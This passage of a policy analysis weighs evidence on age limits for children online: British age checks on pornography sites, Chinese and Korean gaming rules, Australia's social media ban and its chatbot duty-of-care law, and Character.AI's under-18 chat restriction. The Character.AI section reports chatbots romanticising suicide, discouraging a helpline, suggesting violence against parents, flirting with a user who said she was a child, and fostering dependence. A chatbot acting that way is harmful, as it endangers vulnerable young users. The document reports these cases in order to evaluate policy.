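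BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a study for the British government, cites Ofcom figures showing that daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million in that surge, then fell to 900,000 by November, about 20% above the starting level. Nobody knows how many of them were children, and the peak may have included people who tried a VPN once out of curiosity.

By June 2026, the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all had age checks, as did 64 of the top 100. Another ten of the top 100 blocked British users, leaving 26 open to anyone. Smaller sites are much less likely to check ages, and Ofcom estimates that Britons visit around 20,000 pornography services. Ofcom followed traffic to 17 sites without checks and found that ten gained visitors, including one that grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of top-100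 sites with checks has been falling, because sites without them have become popular enough to enter the list.

### What British children still see

Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) also observed children directly, using tracking software installed on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 with their families' consent. Over 28 days, 8% of the children visited a pornography service, and 4% visited one without an age check. Nearly two-thirds of the visits lasted less than ten seconds. A visit could consist of only an age-check page, so at most 8% of the tracked children saw pornography on these sites while the software was recording.

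Some of the children who made very short visits were clearly looking for a site they could get into, though other short visits could mean that the checks stopped a child. In a round of tracking before the checks, one 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. In the later round he visited 25 sites for a total of an hour, including 25 minutes on one without a check. He was one of five children who visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before, so counting only Pornhub's users would overstate how well the checks worked.

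Such a count would not have included the heaviest user, a child who spent almost 16 hours in the month on sites offering drawn and animated pornography, none of which checked ages. This child spent more time on pornography sites than all the other children in the study combined, and Ofcom left the child out of its main averages. Among the rest, a tenth of those who visited any pornography site accounted for 78% of the time spent on such sites. An access limit can therefore turn away most children while hardly affecting the few who use the product most.

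Children in the study knew about the tracking, and turning on a VPN on an iPhone switches off the tracking software, so the study tends to miss children who evade the checks. Ofcom also recruited families differently in the two rounds, so the rounds can be compared only for those five children.

Surveys allow a few comparisons over time. The table combines figures from Ofcom with the VPN figures that BMG Research cites.

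| Measure in Britain | Before the checks | After the checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 11 to 17, recalled any harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% |
| Aged 11 to 17, saw or heard something inappropriate that upset them | 29% | 24% |
| Aged 15 to 17, visited one of the three biggest dating apps in a month | 12% | 12% |
| Daily users of VPN apps, all ages | about 750,000 | 1.5 million, then 900,000 |

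The first row is a poor test of pornography checks because it also covers bullying, violence, suicide and eating disorders, and children encounter much of this on social media. The charity Internet Matters told Ofcom that children's exposure to most kinds of harmful content had fallen modestly, but their exposure to pornography had risen. The fall in upsetting experiences is more encouraging, though the same survey found no fall when children were shown a list of harmful content and asked what they had seen.

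The dating apps are a more direct test, since they use age checks to keep minors out completely. The share of older teenagers who visited them did not change. Several of the apps estimated users' ages from their faces and did not ask people who looked close to 18 for further proof. They have since begun to tighten their checks. The figures come from fewer than 200 teenagers in each month, so a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.

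Children's own accounts suggest that most circumvention needs no technical skill. BMG surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, and 39% said they had got round some kind of age check. The most common way to pose as someone older was to give a false birth date. Only 10% of all the children had bypassed a check by changing their apparent location. More than half (53%) had chosen a website, app or game because it had no check or one that was easy to evade, and counts of failed or evaded checks would not include this substitution.

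VPN use is a poor measure of circumvention among children. A quarter of the children surveyed had used a VPN, most often to keep their activity private, and 43% of these users said a parent paid for it. In the previous three months, 7% of 13- to 17-year-olds had both used a VPN and seen explicit sexual content, but the survey can't establish that they saw it because of the VPN.

### China's limits on playing time

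Playing-time limits on games resemble the daily time limits in California's SB 1119 more than a ban. In November 2019, China capped play for under-18s at 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Games companies had to link accounts to players' real identities.

David Zendle and colleagues examined this rule in a 2023 paper, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered more than 7 billion hours of play on over 2 billion accounts in China. They counted play as heavy if an account was in use for more than four hours a day, at least six days a week.

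The limit was meant to make heavy play less common. Instead, accounts became 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, an increase too small to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Their additional analysis of the stricter 2021 rule did not change their conclusion.

The dataset's main gap is that it contains no ages, and its size does not make up for this. The games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors had a similar share of heavy play on Unity's games, the limit could have ended all of their heavy play and reduced the total by only about 6%. A slight rise among adults would have hidden that fall. The study is good evidence against a large fall in heavy play overall, but the effect on children remains uncertain.

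The 2021 rule allowed minors to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time fell to 0.7% that September. But the company could count only accounts it knew belonged to minors, so a child playing on a grandmother's account was counted as an adult. In a 2022 survey by Niko Partners, a market research firm, 29% of young players were still playing for more than three hours a week. Many of them used an adult's identity, some with a parent's permission.

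Tencent began asking people who played at night on adult accounts to scan their faces, and took action against businesses that rented accounts out. These measures made it harder for children to borrow adult accounts, but a parent can still scan their own face for a child. Age checks on chatbots would have the same weakness, because a check usually shows who opened an account, not who is typing.

### South Korea's night-time ban

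South Korea's "shutdown law" barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. from November 2011, mainly to protect their sleep. A 2018 paper by Choi and colleagues, *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, compared children young enough to be covered with older teenagers. Internet use fell more among the younger group in 2012, the law's first full year, but they found no meaningful improvement in later years. An often-quoted estimate puts the gain in sleep at about a minute and a half a night.

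A small average effect can include a larger benefit for a few children. Most 14-year-olds were not playing at 2 a.m., so even a law that got every night-time player to bed would have added little to the average. Researchers would have needed to follow those players to find out whether the law helped them. Some could get around it by logging in with a parent's identity number or switching to a game on their phones.

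The move to phones was one of the main reasons for repeal. The law had largely exempted mobile games, which were a minor concern in 2011 but had become the most popular kind by 2021. The government also said it wanted to respect young people's rights and let families decide. It kept an existing scheme under which parents or children can ask games companies to set limits.

The game *Minecraft* added to the pressure to repeal Korea's law against children playing after midnight. When Microsoft moved the game's players to a new account system, it required Korean players to be adults, because its accounts could not block only children and only at night. The law thus led the company to exclude children at all hours. New York's list of prohibited chatbot features could likewise lead small companies to exclude children entirely.

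### What defenders can claim

Age checks can be justified even if they don't stop a determined 16-year-old, because a check that takes a minute to evade can still protect a ten-year-old who clicks on the wrong link. According to the BBC, Ofcom said the new law was achieving its main purpose, which was to prevent children from easily coming across pornography without looking for it. Before the checks began, the Children's Commissioner for England had reported that few children sought out violent or extreme pornography, so most who saw it had not been looking for it.

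The British data are compatible with this argument. Most of the children who visited pornography sites in Ofcom's tracking study had arrived from a search engine at least once, which suggests that many of those still visiting did so deliberately. But without a comparable figure from before the checks, nobody can say how many accidental visits the checks prevented. Much accidental exposure also happens away from pornography sites. Among the children in BMG's survey who had recently seen explicit content, 40% had come across it while scrolling and 25% had been searching for it.

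Enforcement can also improve. XVideos ignored the American state laws but checks ages in Britain, where the national regulator, Ofcom, can impose large fines. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of these services had since added checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers, one of them £1.35 million. Google and Bing have agreed to work on making sites without checks harder to find. For the United States, Brown and colleagues discuss checks built into phones and computers, which would tell a site the user's age even if the user has a VPN. They note that this would not affect sites that ignore the law.

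For chatbots, the argument about casual exposure is strongest for children who have not yet used one. A child may try a companion chatbot because a friend mentioned it, and a small obstacle could be enough to prevent the first conversation. The same obstacle would do less to deter a teenager who already talks to a character every night. In both the pornography and the gaming data, the evidence of protection is weakest for the heaviest users.

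### A chatbot has no library to classify

A regulator can look through a website and decide whether more than a third of its content is pornographic. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that this test makes no sense for a chatbot, which generates each reply in response to what the user types. The same chatbot can help a user with algebra and later play a jealous boyfriend. A law must define the product by what it can do or what it is for, as the GUARD Act does with companions, or regulate the replies.

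Because chatbots have no fixed stock of material, companies can also withhold sexual role-play from everyone who has not proved their age and leave the rest of the product open. The chatbot would still be useful, whereas Pornhub would have very little left without pornography. Several British social media services already take this approach, asking for an age check only when someone tries to open adult material. But an age check for sexual role-play would not catch a conversation about homework that gradually turned into a dangerous one about suicide.

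Some companies may prefer to infer age from behaviour, as OpenAI does. Ofcom has serious doubts about this method on social media. It estimated how many children used four services and compared those estimates with the number of users to whom each service applied its child protections. In some cases the services' figures were consistently lower. Ofcom also counted people who were not logged in, which may explain part of the gap. A system that learns from behaviour needs time to observe it, so it can't keep a child out of the first conversations.

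VPNs may matter less for chatbots than for pornography. A VPN makes a user appear to be in a place without the rule, which doesn't help if the company applies the same age check in every country. Switching to another service may also be harder. Free video sites are much alike, but a teenager can't easily move a companion chatbot's memory of two years of conversations to a rival app. That could reduce the number who switch and make the loss worse for those who are shut out.

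A user who wants to switch can move to a foreign service or download an open model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and use it on a home computer. Pornography regulators have not had to deal with the second option. Tech Policy Press warns that open models are improving rapidly and that badly designed age rules could push children towards the least protected products. Setting up an open model still takes more effort than opening another website.

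## Australia: an account ban, age checks on companions and a duty of care

Within a year, Australia has tried three ways of protecting children online. In December 2025 it banned social media accounts for under-16s. In March 2026 it began requiring age checks on companion chatbots. In November 2026 its parliament passed a law that makes online services, including chatbots, responsible for reducing foreseeable harm to their users.

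The account ban has produced the most evidence. Three months after it began, about seven in ten children who had held an account still had one. Half of the children with accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The results therefore show more about how companies act when they are legally required to exclude children than about what happens to children who lose access.

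### Most children kept their accounts

The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and a company that fails risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered ten platforms to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Because the law restricts only accounts, a child may still watch YouTube without signing in.

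The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 and a parent of each, carried out in November and December 2025 and repeated in March and April 2026. The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

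The regulator questioned the same children twice, so it could track those who started with an account. Of every 100, about 71 still had one after three months. Another 19 had no account but still used a restricted platform, and about 6 had used none in the previous four weeks. The rest gave unclear answers.

In the first section's model, k, the share who kept access, was 71% if the danger comes from having an account and 90% if it comes from using the platform at all. How much this distinction matters for chatbots depends on the product, because a companion that remembers its user normally needs an account, while ChatGPT can answer a child who has not signed in.

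The survey also shows that closed accounts are a poor measure of success, because a company that reported only its closures would have overstated the number of children it had removed. About 35% of the children who had held accounts said a platform had closed one because of the ban, but only about 25% had no account left. Some of the children who lost an account must have had accounts on other platforms or opened new ones.

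### Platform inaction or evasion by children

The regulator asked children who still had accounts why they had been able to keep them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children with an account |
| --- | --- |
| The platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
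| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after the platform closed the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account, but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and the platform restored the account | 2.5% |

The second row is hard to classify because the most common form of evasion was also a failure by the platform. The eSafety Commissioner treats listing a false age as evasion, but it had told companies before the ban that a self-declared age was not enough. A 14-year-old who had entered a false birth date years earlier did nothing new when the ban began, and kept the account because the platform still relied on that date.

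Parents' comments in the survey describe both kinds of failure. One parent wrote that their daughter's accounts had stayed open even though she had given her real date of birth when she signed up. Another wrote that a platform's software had scanned the faces of their two children, aged 15 and 13, and judged both to be over 16. Checking every user's face might have caught the daughter, but it did not catch these two children.

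Among children who still had YouTube accounts, 48.7% said YouTube had not asked their age, compared with 28.2% for Facebook. Yet the share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, the largest fall of any platform. YouTube may have closed accounts that already listed an age under 16, which it could do without asking. The share of children who watched YouTube fell only from 78.0% to 73.6%, which was not statistically significant by the regulator's standard.

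### What the survey can't separate

The survey has no comparison group of similar children whom the ban did not affect. Any difference between the two rounds therefore mixes several things:

observed change = effect of the ban + season + ageing + publicity + chance

Because the ban began across the whole country on one day, researchers had no comparison group that would let them subtract the effects of the seasons and of children growing older. The nearest substitute was the 218 children, out of 1,021 questioned in the second round of the survey, who were 16 or older by then, but the eSafety Commissioner left them out of its analysis. They would have been an imperfect comparison, since sixteen-year-olds use social media more than ten-year-olds, but a shift that also appeared among them would be unlikely to come from the ban.

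Factors other than the ban also affected the results. Children did more homework in the second round, probably because the first had fallen at the end of the school year and the start of the summer holidays. They were also older in the second round, and children tend to open accounts as they get older, so the fall in account holding might have been slightly larger if they had stayed the same age.

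The lack of a comparison group also makes it hard to tell whether children moved to other products. The share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day from 26.4% to 29.0%. More children used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, but more also used Reddit, which it did cover.

Girls used messaging services more often but used social media as often as before, while boys used social media less often without a significant increase in messaging. These differences do not fit the idea that children replaced social media with messaging, since those who used more of one should then have used less of the other. Perhaps some girls were preparing to lose their accounts. One parent described a daughter who had swapped phone numbers with her friends and set up a WhatsApp group before the ban.

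Children did not use AI chatbots significantly more or less often after the ban. This is weak evidence against the fear that a social media ban will drive lonely children to AI companions, because few children had lost access that they needed to replace. About nine in ten of the original account holders were still on the platforms.

### Why stable wellbeing proves little

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing stayed the same. Before the ban, 43.8% of the children expected it to affect them badly and 19.3% expected it to benefit them. Three months later, 19.9% reported a bad effect, 11.5% a good one and 65.4% no difference.

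Averages could hardly have moved when so few children were affected. About 13% of all the children went from having an account to having none. If the ban changed only their wellbeing, then

average change = 0.13 × change among those children

The smallest changes that the regulator reported as significant were about 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how much children normally differ from one another. To move the average that far, the children who lost their accounts would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large gain. The average would also have hidden serious distress among a few children who had lost their main source of support.

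Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed the ban had ended it. The eSafety Commissioner adds that publicity before the ban may have made parents unusually attentive in the first round. A parent who thinks a child is off a platform is less likely to set up controls or notice trouble there. The same could happen with a chatbot ban that many children evade.

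Children's beliefs about one another changed more than their behaviour. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought those without it were missing out. This is an advantage of an access limit, because a family that bans social media on its own isolates its child, while a national ban could make it normal to do without. The advantage would probably be smaller for companion chatbots, since a 13-year-old joins Snapchat because friends are there but can talk to a chatbot whether or not anyone else does.

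### Comparing children just under and just over 16

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to make up for the lack of a comparison group by comparing people just below the age limit with people just above it, as Carpenter and Dobkin did in their study of the drinking age. If the ban works, social media use should jump at the 16th birthday. The researchers surveyed 436 adolescents before the ban and 408 of them again about three months after it began.

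The researchers fitted one line to the use reported by children under 16 and another to the use reported by those over 16, giving more weight to children closer to their 16th birthday. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at age 16.

For daily use of social media, the estimated gap was about −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83. Since a percentage can't change by more than 100 points, that interval includes almost every possible value. The estimate for time spent on social media was less imprecise but still uncertain, at −0.35 units, with an interval from −1.65 to +0.96, on a seven-point scale where most steps represent an hour a day.

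The intervals are so wide because most participants were too far from their 16th birthday to be included. The analysis of daily use covered only 87 children, and the analysis of time spent covered 135. Even the full planned sample was meant to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, far more than a lightly enforced ban was likely to cause. The study could not have detected a moderate success, so it does not show that the ban did nothing.

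The comparison has other problems. Australians can start learning to drive at 16, and many leave school or start its senior years at about that age, so their use of social media might change without any law. The children on either side of the age cutoff also differed in their families' economic circumstances. If the ban removed 15-year-olds from Instagram, their 16-year-old friends might find it less attractive, which would shrink the gap between the two groups even if the ban was working.

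A rougher comparison of the same children suggests that the ban did reduce use. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group's use would otherwise have risen like the older group's, the ban reduced it by roughly 17 points. Barnes and colleagues did not plan this comparison, the groups are small, and the older teenagers may have had their own reasons for using social media more. Even so, the comparison makes "no effect" a poor summary of the study.

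### Did the ban fail, or did platforms barely apply it?

Barnes and colleagues consider two main readings of their results. One is that social media may be so much a part of teenagers' lives that an age limit can't do much about it. The other, which they lean towards, is that the platforms may not have applied the limit properly, in which case nobody has yet tested it.

Their data on access support their view. Among the under-16s who still used restricted platforms, 54% of the 12- and 13-year-olds and 68% of the 14- and 15-year-olds did so through their own accounts. The most common age check was asking children how old they were. Only 13% of the younger group and 27% of the older one had been asked for a picture of themselves, and even fewer had been asked for official identification. Children who wanted to stay on a platform seldom needed to hide, and VPN use was only 2% to 3%.

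Barnes and colleagues recruited their own participants, two-thirds of them from New South Wales and some through social media advertisements, and found the same weak checks as the regulator's survey. This agreement matters because the regulator both enforces the ban and is evaluating it, which gives it a reason to blame the companies. However, Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped to design the evaluation, and outside academics reviewed the report.

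But platform inaction does not show that a well-enforced ban would have succeeded. Low evasion is to be expected when platforms do little to enforce a ban. In Britain, daily use of VPN apps doubled when pornography sites introduced serious age checks. Australian children already had other methods. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 29% of the 12- and 13-year-olds who used restricted platforms did so through someone else's account, and 19% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had a fake one. Stricter checks would block some of these methods and make others more popular.

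In the regulator's survey, about three-quarters of the children who no longer had an account were still using a restricted platform without one. If stricter enforcement had the same result for children who still have accounts, most of them would become guests. That might still help, because guests can't receive private messages from strangers and platforms have less information about what will keep guests watching. But guests also lose any protections that platforms attach to children's accounts.

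The policy's design also made inaction by companies predictable, because Parliament asked businesses to remove customers and let them choose the method. An age limit on chatbots would have the same problem, since a company has little reason to look closely at a user who says she is 18. The GUARD Act would address this by requiring stricter checks than most Australian children encountered.

The poor result could also improve with time. Barnes and colleagues think the ban may most help children who have not started using social media, and that its full effects may take a decade to appear. This fits Canadian evidence on e-cigarettes, where an age limit discouraged people from starting but also made existing users less likely to stop. Most Australian children in these studies were already social media users.

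### Stronger enforcement

The regulator published an update on compliance on 31 March 2026 and said it was moving towards enforcement. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* records that on 1 July the lower house passed a bill to strengthen enforcement. According to the Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026), the bill would double the fines and widen the regulator's powers. The institute, a think tank opposed to the ban, accused the government of "apparent desperation to catch someone" for breaking it. Higher fines could matter a great deal if companies have been ignoring the law because breaking it is cheap, but they would do less to stop a 13-year-old who looks 17 from passing a facial age check.

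Sophie Scamps, an independent member of parliament, made a different objection in *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*. She said online communities can give some young people support they may not find around them. She also argued that removing children was not enough and that the bill would not fix platforms that are unsafe by design. She wanted a duty of care that would make them safer for everyone.

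The regulator collected a further round of survey data in June and July 2026 and plans others at 12 and 24 months. It will also use interviews, smartphone tracking and administrative records. Tracking should help with children who misreport their use, and larger samples will let the regulator compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That comparison could mislead, because children who lose an account and don't open another may have cared less about it, and so could look healthier for reasons unrelated to the ban.

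### Age checks for companion chatbots

Industry codes that took effect in March 2026, while the regulator was carrying out its second survey, require companion chatbot services to check users' ages before showing them sexual or other material unsuitable for children. As under the British plan, this limits access to an app that offers little besides sexual role-play, but only restricts features in an app with other uses.

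The regulator had already questioned four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, about how they protected children. Their responses limited access in different ways. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s worldwide, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Chai put its chatbot behind a paywall.

When a company withdraws from Australia, adults lose access as well as children. By leaving, Chub AI avoided the cost of checking Australians' ages, as Pornhub did by blocking users in most American states with age-check laws. A determined user can try a VPN or look for a similar service. Whether Australians are safer depends on which services leave. If the services with the weakest safeguards leave first, the remaining alternatives are less dangerous on average, and h(m) in the earlier model falls. If careful companies leave and careless ones ignore the law, h(m) rises.

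A paywall is a crude age check, because many children don't have a bank card but some can use a parent's. It may also fail to protect people who depend on a companion, since they may pay while those who were only curious will leave. The number of users could fall sharply even if most of those at risk from dependence stay, and the company would then earn all its subscription income from them.

Because a foreign company can ignore the codes, the regulator has threatened to act against app stores and search engines that lead people to services without age checks. This could work better than pursuing small companies one at a time, because most teenagers find apps through a few large stores, and those stores have Australian businesses to protect. It would not stop someone from opening a website from a link a friend sent, or from running a downloaded model at home.

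Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026) describes a campaign in June 2026 to extend the account ban to chatbots. Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was central to the campaign. Jeannie Paterson, a professor at the University of Melbourne, warned that companions mirror their users and encourage their ideas until conversations become "more and more delusional". Adults can have delusions too, so this is also a reason to change how companions respond to them. By October, Chaney was proposing a rule about chatbots' behaviour.

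### The duty of care

The Australian Government published its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) as a draft on 8 September. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October with Chaney's chatbot amendment, which the government had accepted. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said the night before that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call" for parliament.

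Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the amendment's wording from a Guardian report. The amendment covers chatbot behaviour that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and leads a child to depend on the chatbot as a substitute for relationships with people. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, the amendment adds this behaviour to the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct, but does not prohibit children from using chatbots.

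The second condition makes this much narrower than a ban on affectionate chatbots. Suppose a 15-year-old with plenty of friends spends ten minutes a day with a chatbot that plays her boyfriend. It simulates intimacy, but she may not depend on it, and it has not replaced anyone. New York's law would prohibit the chatbot from implying a personal relationship at all, while under the Australian wording a regulator would have to show that the chatbot also fostered dependence on it instead of on other people.

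That test comes closer to the harm that worries most supporters of limits, but it is harder to apply. An inspector can read a message and decide whether it expresses love, but dependence develops over weeks and shows up in how a child sleeps, studies and spends time with friends. A chatbot company can't see most of this, but it can see how long the child talks, how often the child comes back at night and whether the chatbot tries to stop the child from ending a conversation. Those signs may be enough to justify requiring a change in the chatbot's behaviour, even if they can't prove that it has replaced a friend.

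The amendment also applies to behaviour in any chatbot, so it avoids one weakness of rules for companion apps, which is that few Australian children use those apps. The clause as the House passed it would cover a child who becomes attached to a general-purpose assistant.

The Senate passed the bill 36 to 23 after the government reached a deal with the Greens, and the House gave final approval on 25 November, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports. Accounts of the deal mention larger fines and a right to sue, but no change to the chatbot clause. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* confirms that the law covers chatbot providers and gives online services specific obligations to protect under-18s from harmful material.

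The government had proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) gives the final maximum as that sum or up to 5% of a company's global revenue. If the limit is whichever is higher, the change raises the maximum only for companies with global revenue above about A$2.2 billion. The original maximum would already ruin a small companion app, if the regulator could collect it.

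Australians can also sue companies directly for damages, which might bring internal records about chatbots into court. Companies must assess risks every year, including those from addictive features, and must let users opt out of such features. However, the people who depend on a companion and most need to opt out may be the least willing to do so.

Critics mainly object to the law's vagueness. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, also mentions a possible chilling effect on expression. The objection has some merit for chatbots, because companies don't know how warm a reply may be before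 it counts as simulated intimacy. A cautious company could make its chatbot colder towards an upset child, or exclude children altogether.

Under the duty of care, companies could choose to exclude children but would not have to, and they would have a reason to try something else first. Whether they do may depend on what happens to the age checks. According to Mallesons, the draft law was to replace industry codes and standards, and Information Age reports that the law as passed supersedes industry codes. The March rules for companion chatbots are in such codes. Unless the new system keeps an equivalent age check, Australia will have moved from keeping children away from certain chatbot material to holding companies responsible for how their chatbots affect children.

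## Character.AI closes open-ended chat to under-18s

Character.AI moved towards excluding children, the opposite direction from Australia. In October 2024 a mother sued the company over her son's death, and it spent the next year adding safeguards for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

The change is technically a feature restriction, because teenagers can still log in. But most people come to Character.AI to chat with characters, so it works much like an access limit. It is probably the closest thing yet to a real trial of such a limit on a companion chatbot, though there appear to be no public figures on how many teenagers left, where they went or how they fared.

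### A year of safeguards

Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. According to Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Garcia argued that the chatbots' conversations with her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death. Two Texas families also sued, over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*.

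On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to block sexual conversations with minors, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports. Character.AI then launched a separate version of its chat for teenagers. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that teenagers could no longer edit a character's reply to get round the filter on suggestive content, and that a link to a suicide helpline appeared when a conversation touched on self-harm. The company also planned to tell parents how long their children spent on the site and which characters they talked to most.

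Journalists kept finding safety failures on Character.AI. Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. They were often described as skilled in suicide prevention, but they romanticised suicide in role-play. Dupré writes that one discouraged a reporter from contacting a helpline. This test came before the later safeguards, so it can't show how well they worked. But in October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations, kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

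The reporter was an adult, and the teenage filters would not have applied to her if she was using an adult account. A 13-year-old who gave a false birth date would also have bypassed them. Moderation was also difficult because users had created more than 10 million characters. The company could delete a character that a journalist had found, but anyone could then make another.

### Why the company turned to a limit

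Character.AI announced the change on 29 October 2025. It cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This is a stronger claim than saying the filters had failed, and it fits the view that attachment itself is the danger. According to CCStartup, chief executive Karandeep Anand referred to unanswered questions about long-term effects and to OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable.

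Outside pressure probably influenced the decision more than any new discovery. Dupré notes in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits. In August, Anand had told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app. By October, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI. Senators introduced the GUARD Act the day before the announcement.

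Excluding teenagers was also fairly cheap for Character.AI. Anand said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users gave an age under 18, according to Aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Court documents from the company's later bankruptcy, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), put its computing spending at $10 million a month in 2025. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. A teenager who chatted for hours without paying may therefore have cost the company more than they brought in, even without counting any legal risk.

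### Four weeks' notice

The company immediately limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower this limit over the following weeks. It set a deadline of 25 November, 27 days after the announcement, for removing open-ended chat entirely. The initial limit was a weak start to the phase-out, because published estimates of the average user's time on the site range from 75 minutes to about two hours a day. A typical teenager could have kept chatting about as much as before.

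Teenagers could still reread their old chats, create characters and make videos. The main replacement for chat was Stories, which ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform to go* describes as choose-your-own-adventure tales with AI-generated images and voices. The parents' group complains that some depict disturbing scenes. Anand acknowledged that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on features other than chat, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Stories may suit teenagers who came for adventure, but it offers little to those who want to tell a character about a bad day.

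### How the company decides who is under 18

Character.AI estimates age with its own software, which analyses users' chats and connected accounts. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that the type of character a person chooses is also a factor. The company immediately moves anyone it judges to be under 18 to the restricted version. PiunikaWeb explains that an adult can appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside firm that OpenAI also uses, and that Persona asks for an identity document if the selfie is inconclusive.

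Even a fairly accurate system would inconvenience many adults, because they far outnumber minors on the site. Suppose 10% of 20 million users are minors, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults (both error rates are invented). It would then flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so a third of those flagged would be adults. Another 200,000 minors would keep access.

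In mid-November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some adults had been warned they would lose chat but could not yet find the option to appeal by proving their age. The company said on its support page that it was introducing the feature gradually.

Others did not want to use it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a user who stopped using a platform after it asked for a face check, because they feared being hacked or identified. The researchers inferred ages from what people wrote, so they can't tell whether the check kept out a minor or drove away an adult whom the rule was not meant to exclude.

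It is less clear how well the system keeps minors out. Character.AI said its age software would check both new and existing users. ParentsTogether says new users can open adult accounts without age verification, so a child can lie about their age. Both could be true, because the software can't judge new users until they have chatted for a while.

State attorneys general raised similar objections in an October 2026 court notice, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wrote that the limit applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that people can get round it and that it does not cover Stories. Neither they nor ParentsTogether appear to have published a test in which researchers posing as children opened a set number of accounts and counted how many got past the limit.

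Minors who had already lied about their age are an especially large gap in the restriction. The states cited company records showing that 2.1 million of the 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025 had a declared age under 18. They thought the company had probably misclassified many other minors as adults. If there were as many undeclared minors as declared ones, closing chat to every declared minor would leave half the site's minors in the adult version until the age software found them. The worry is realistic, because many Australian children also stayed on social media under false ages.

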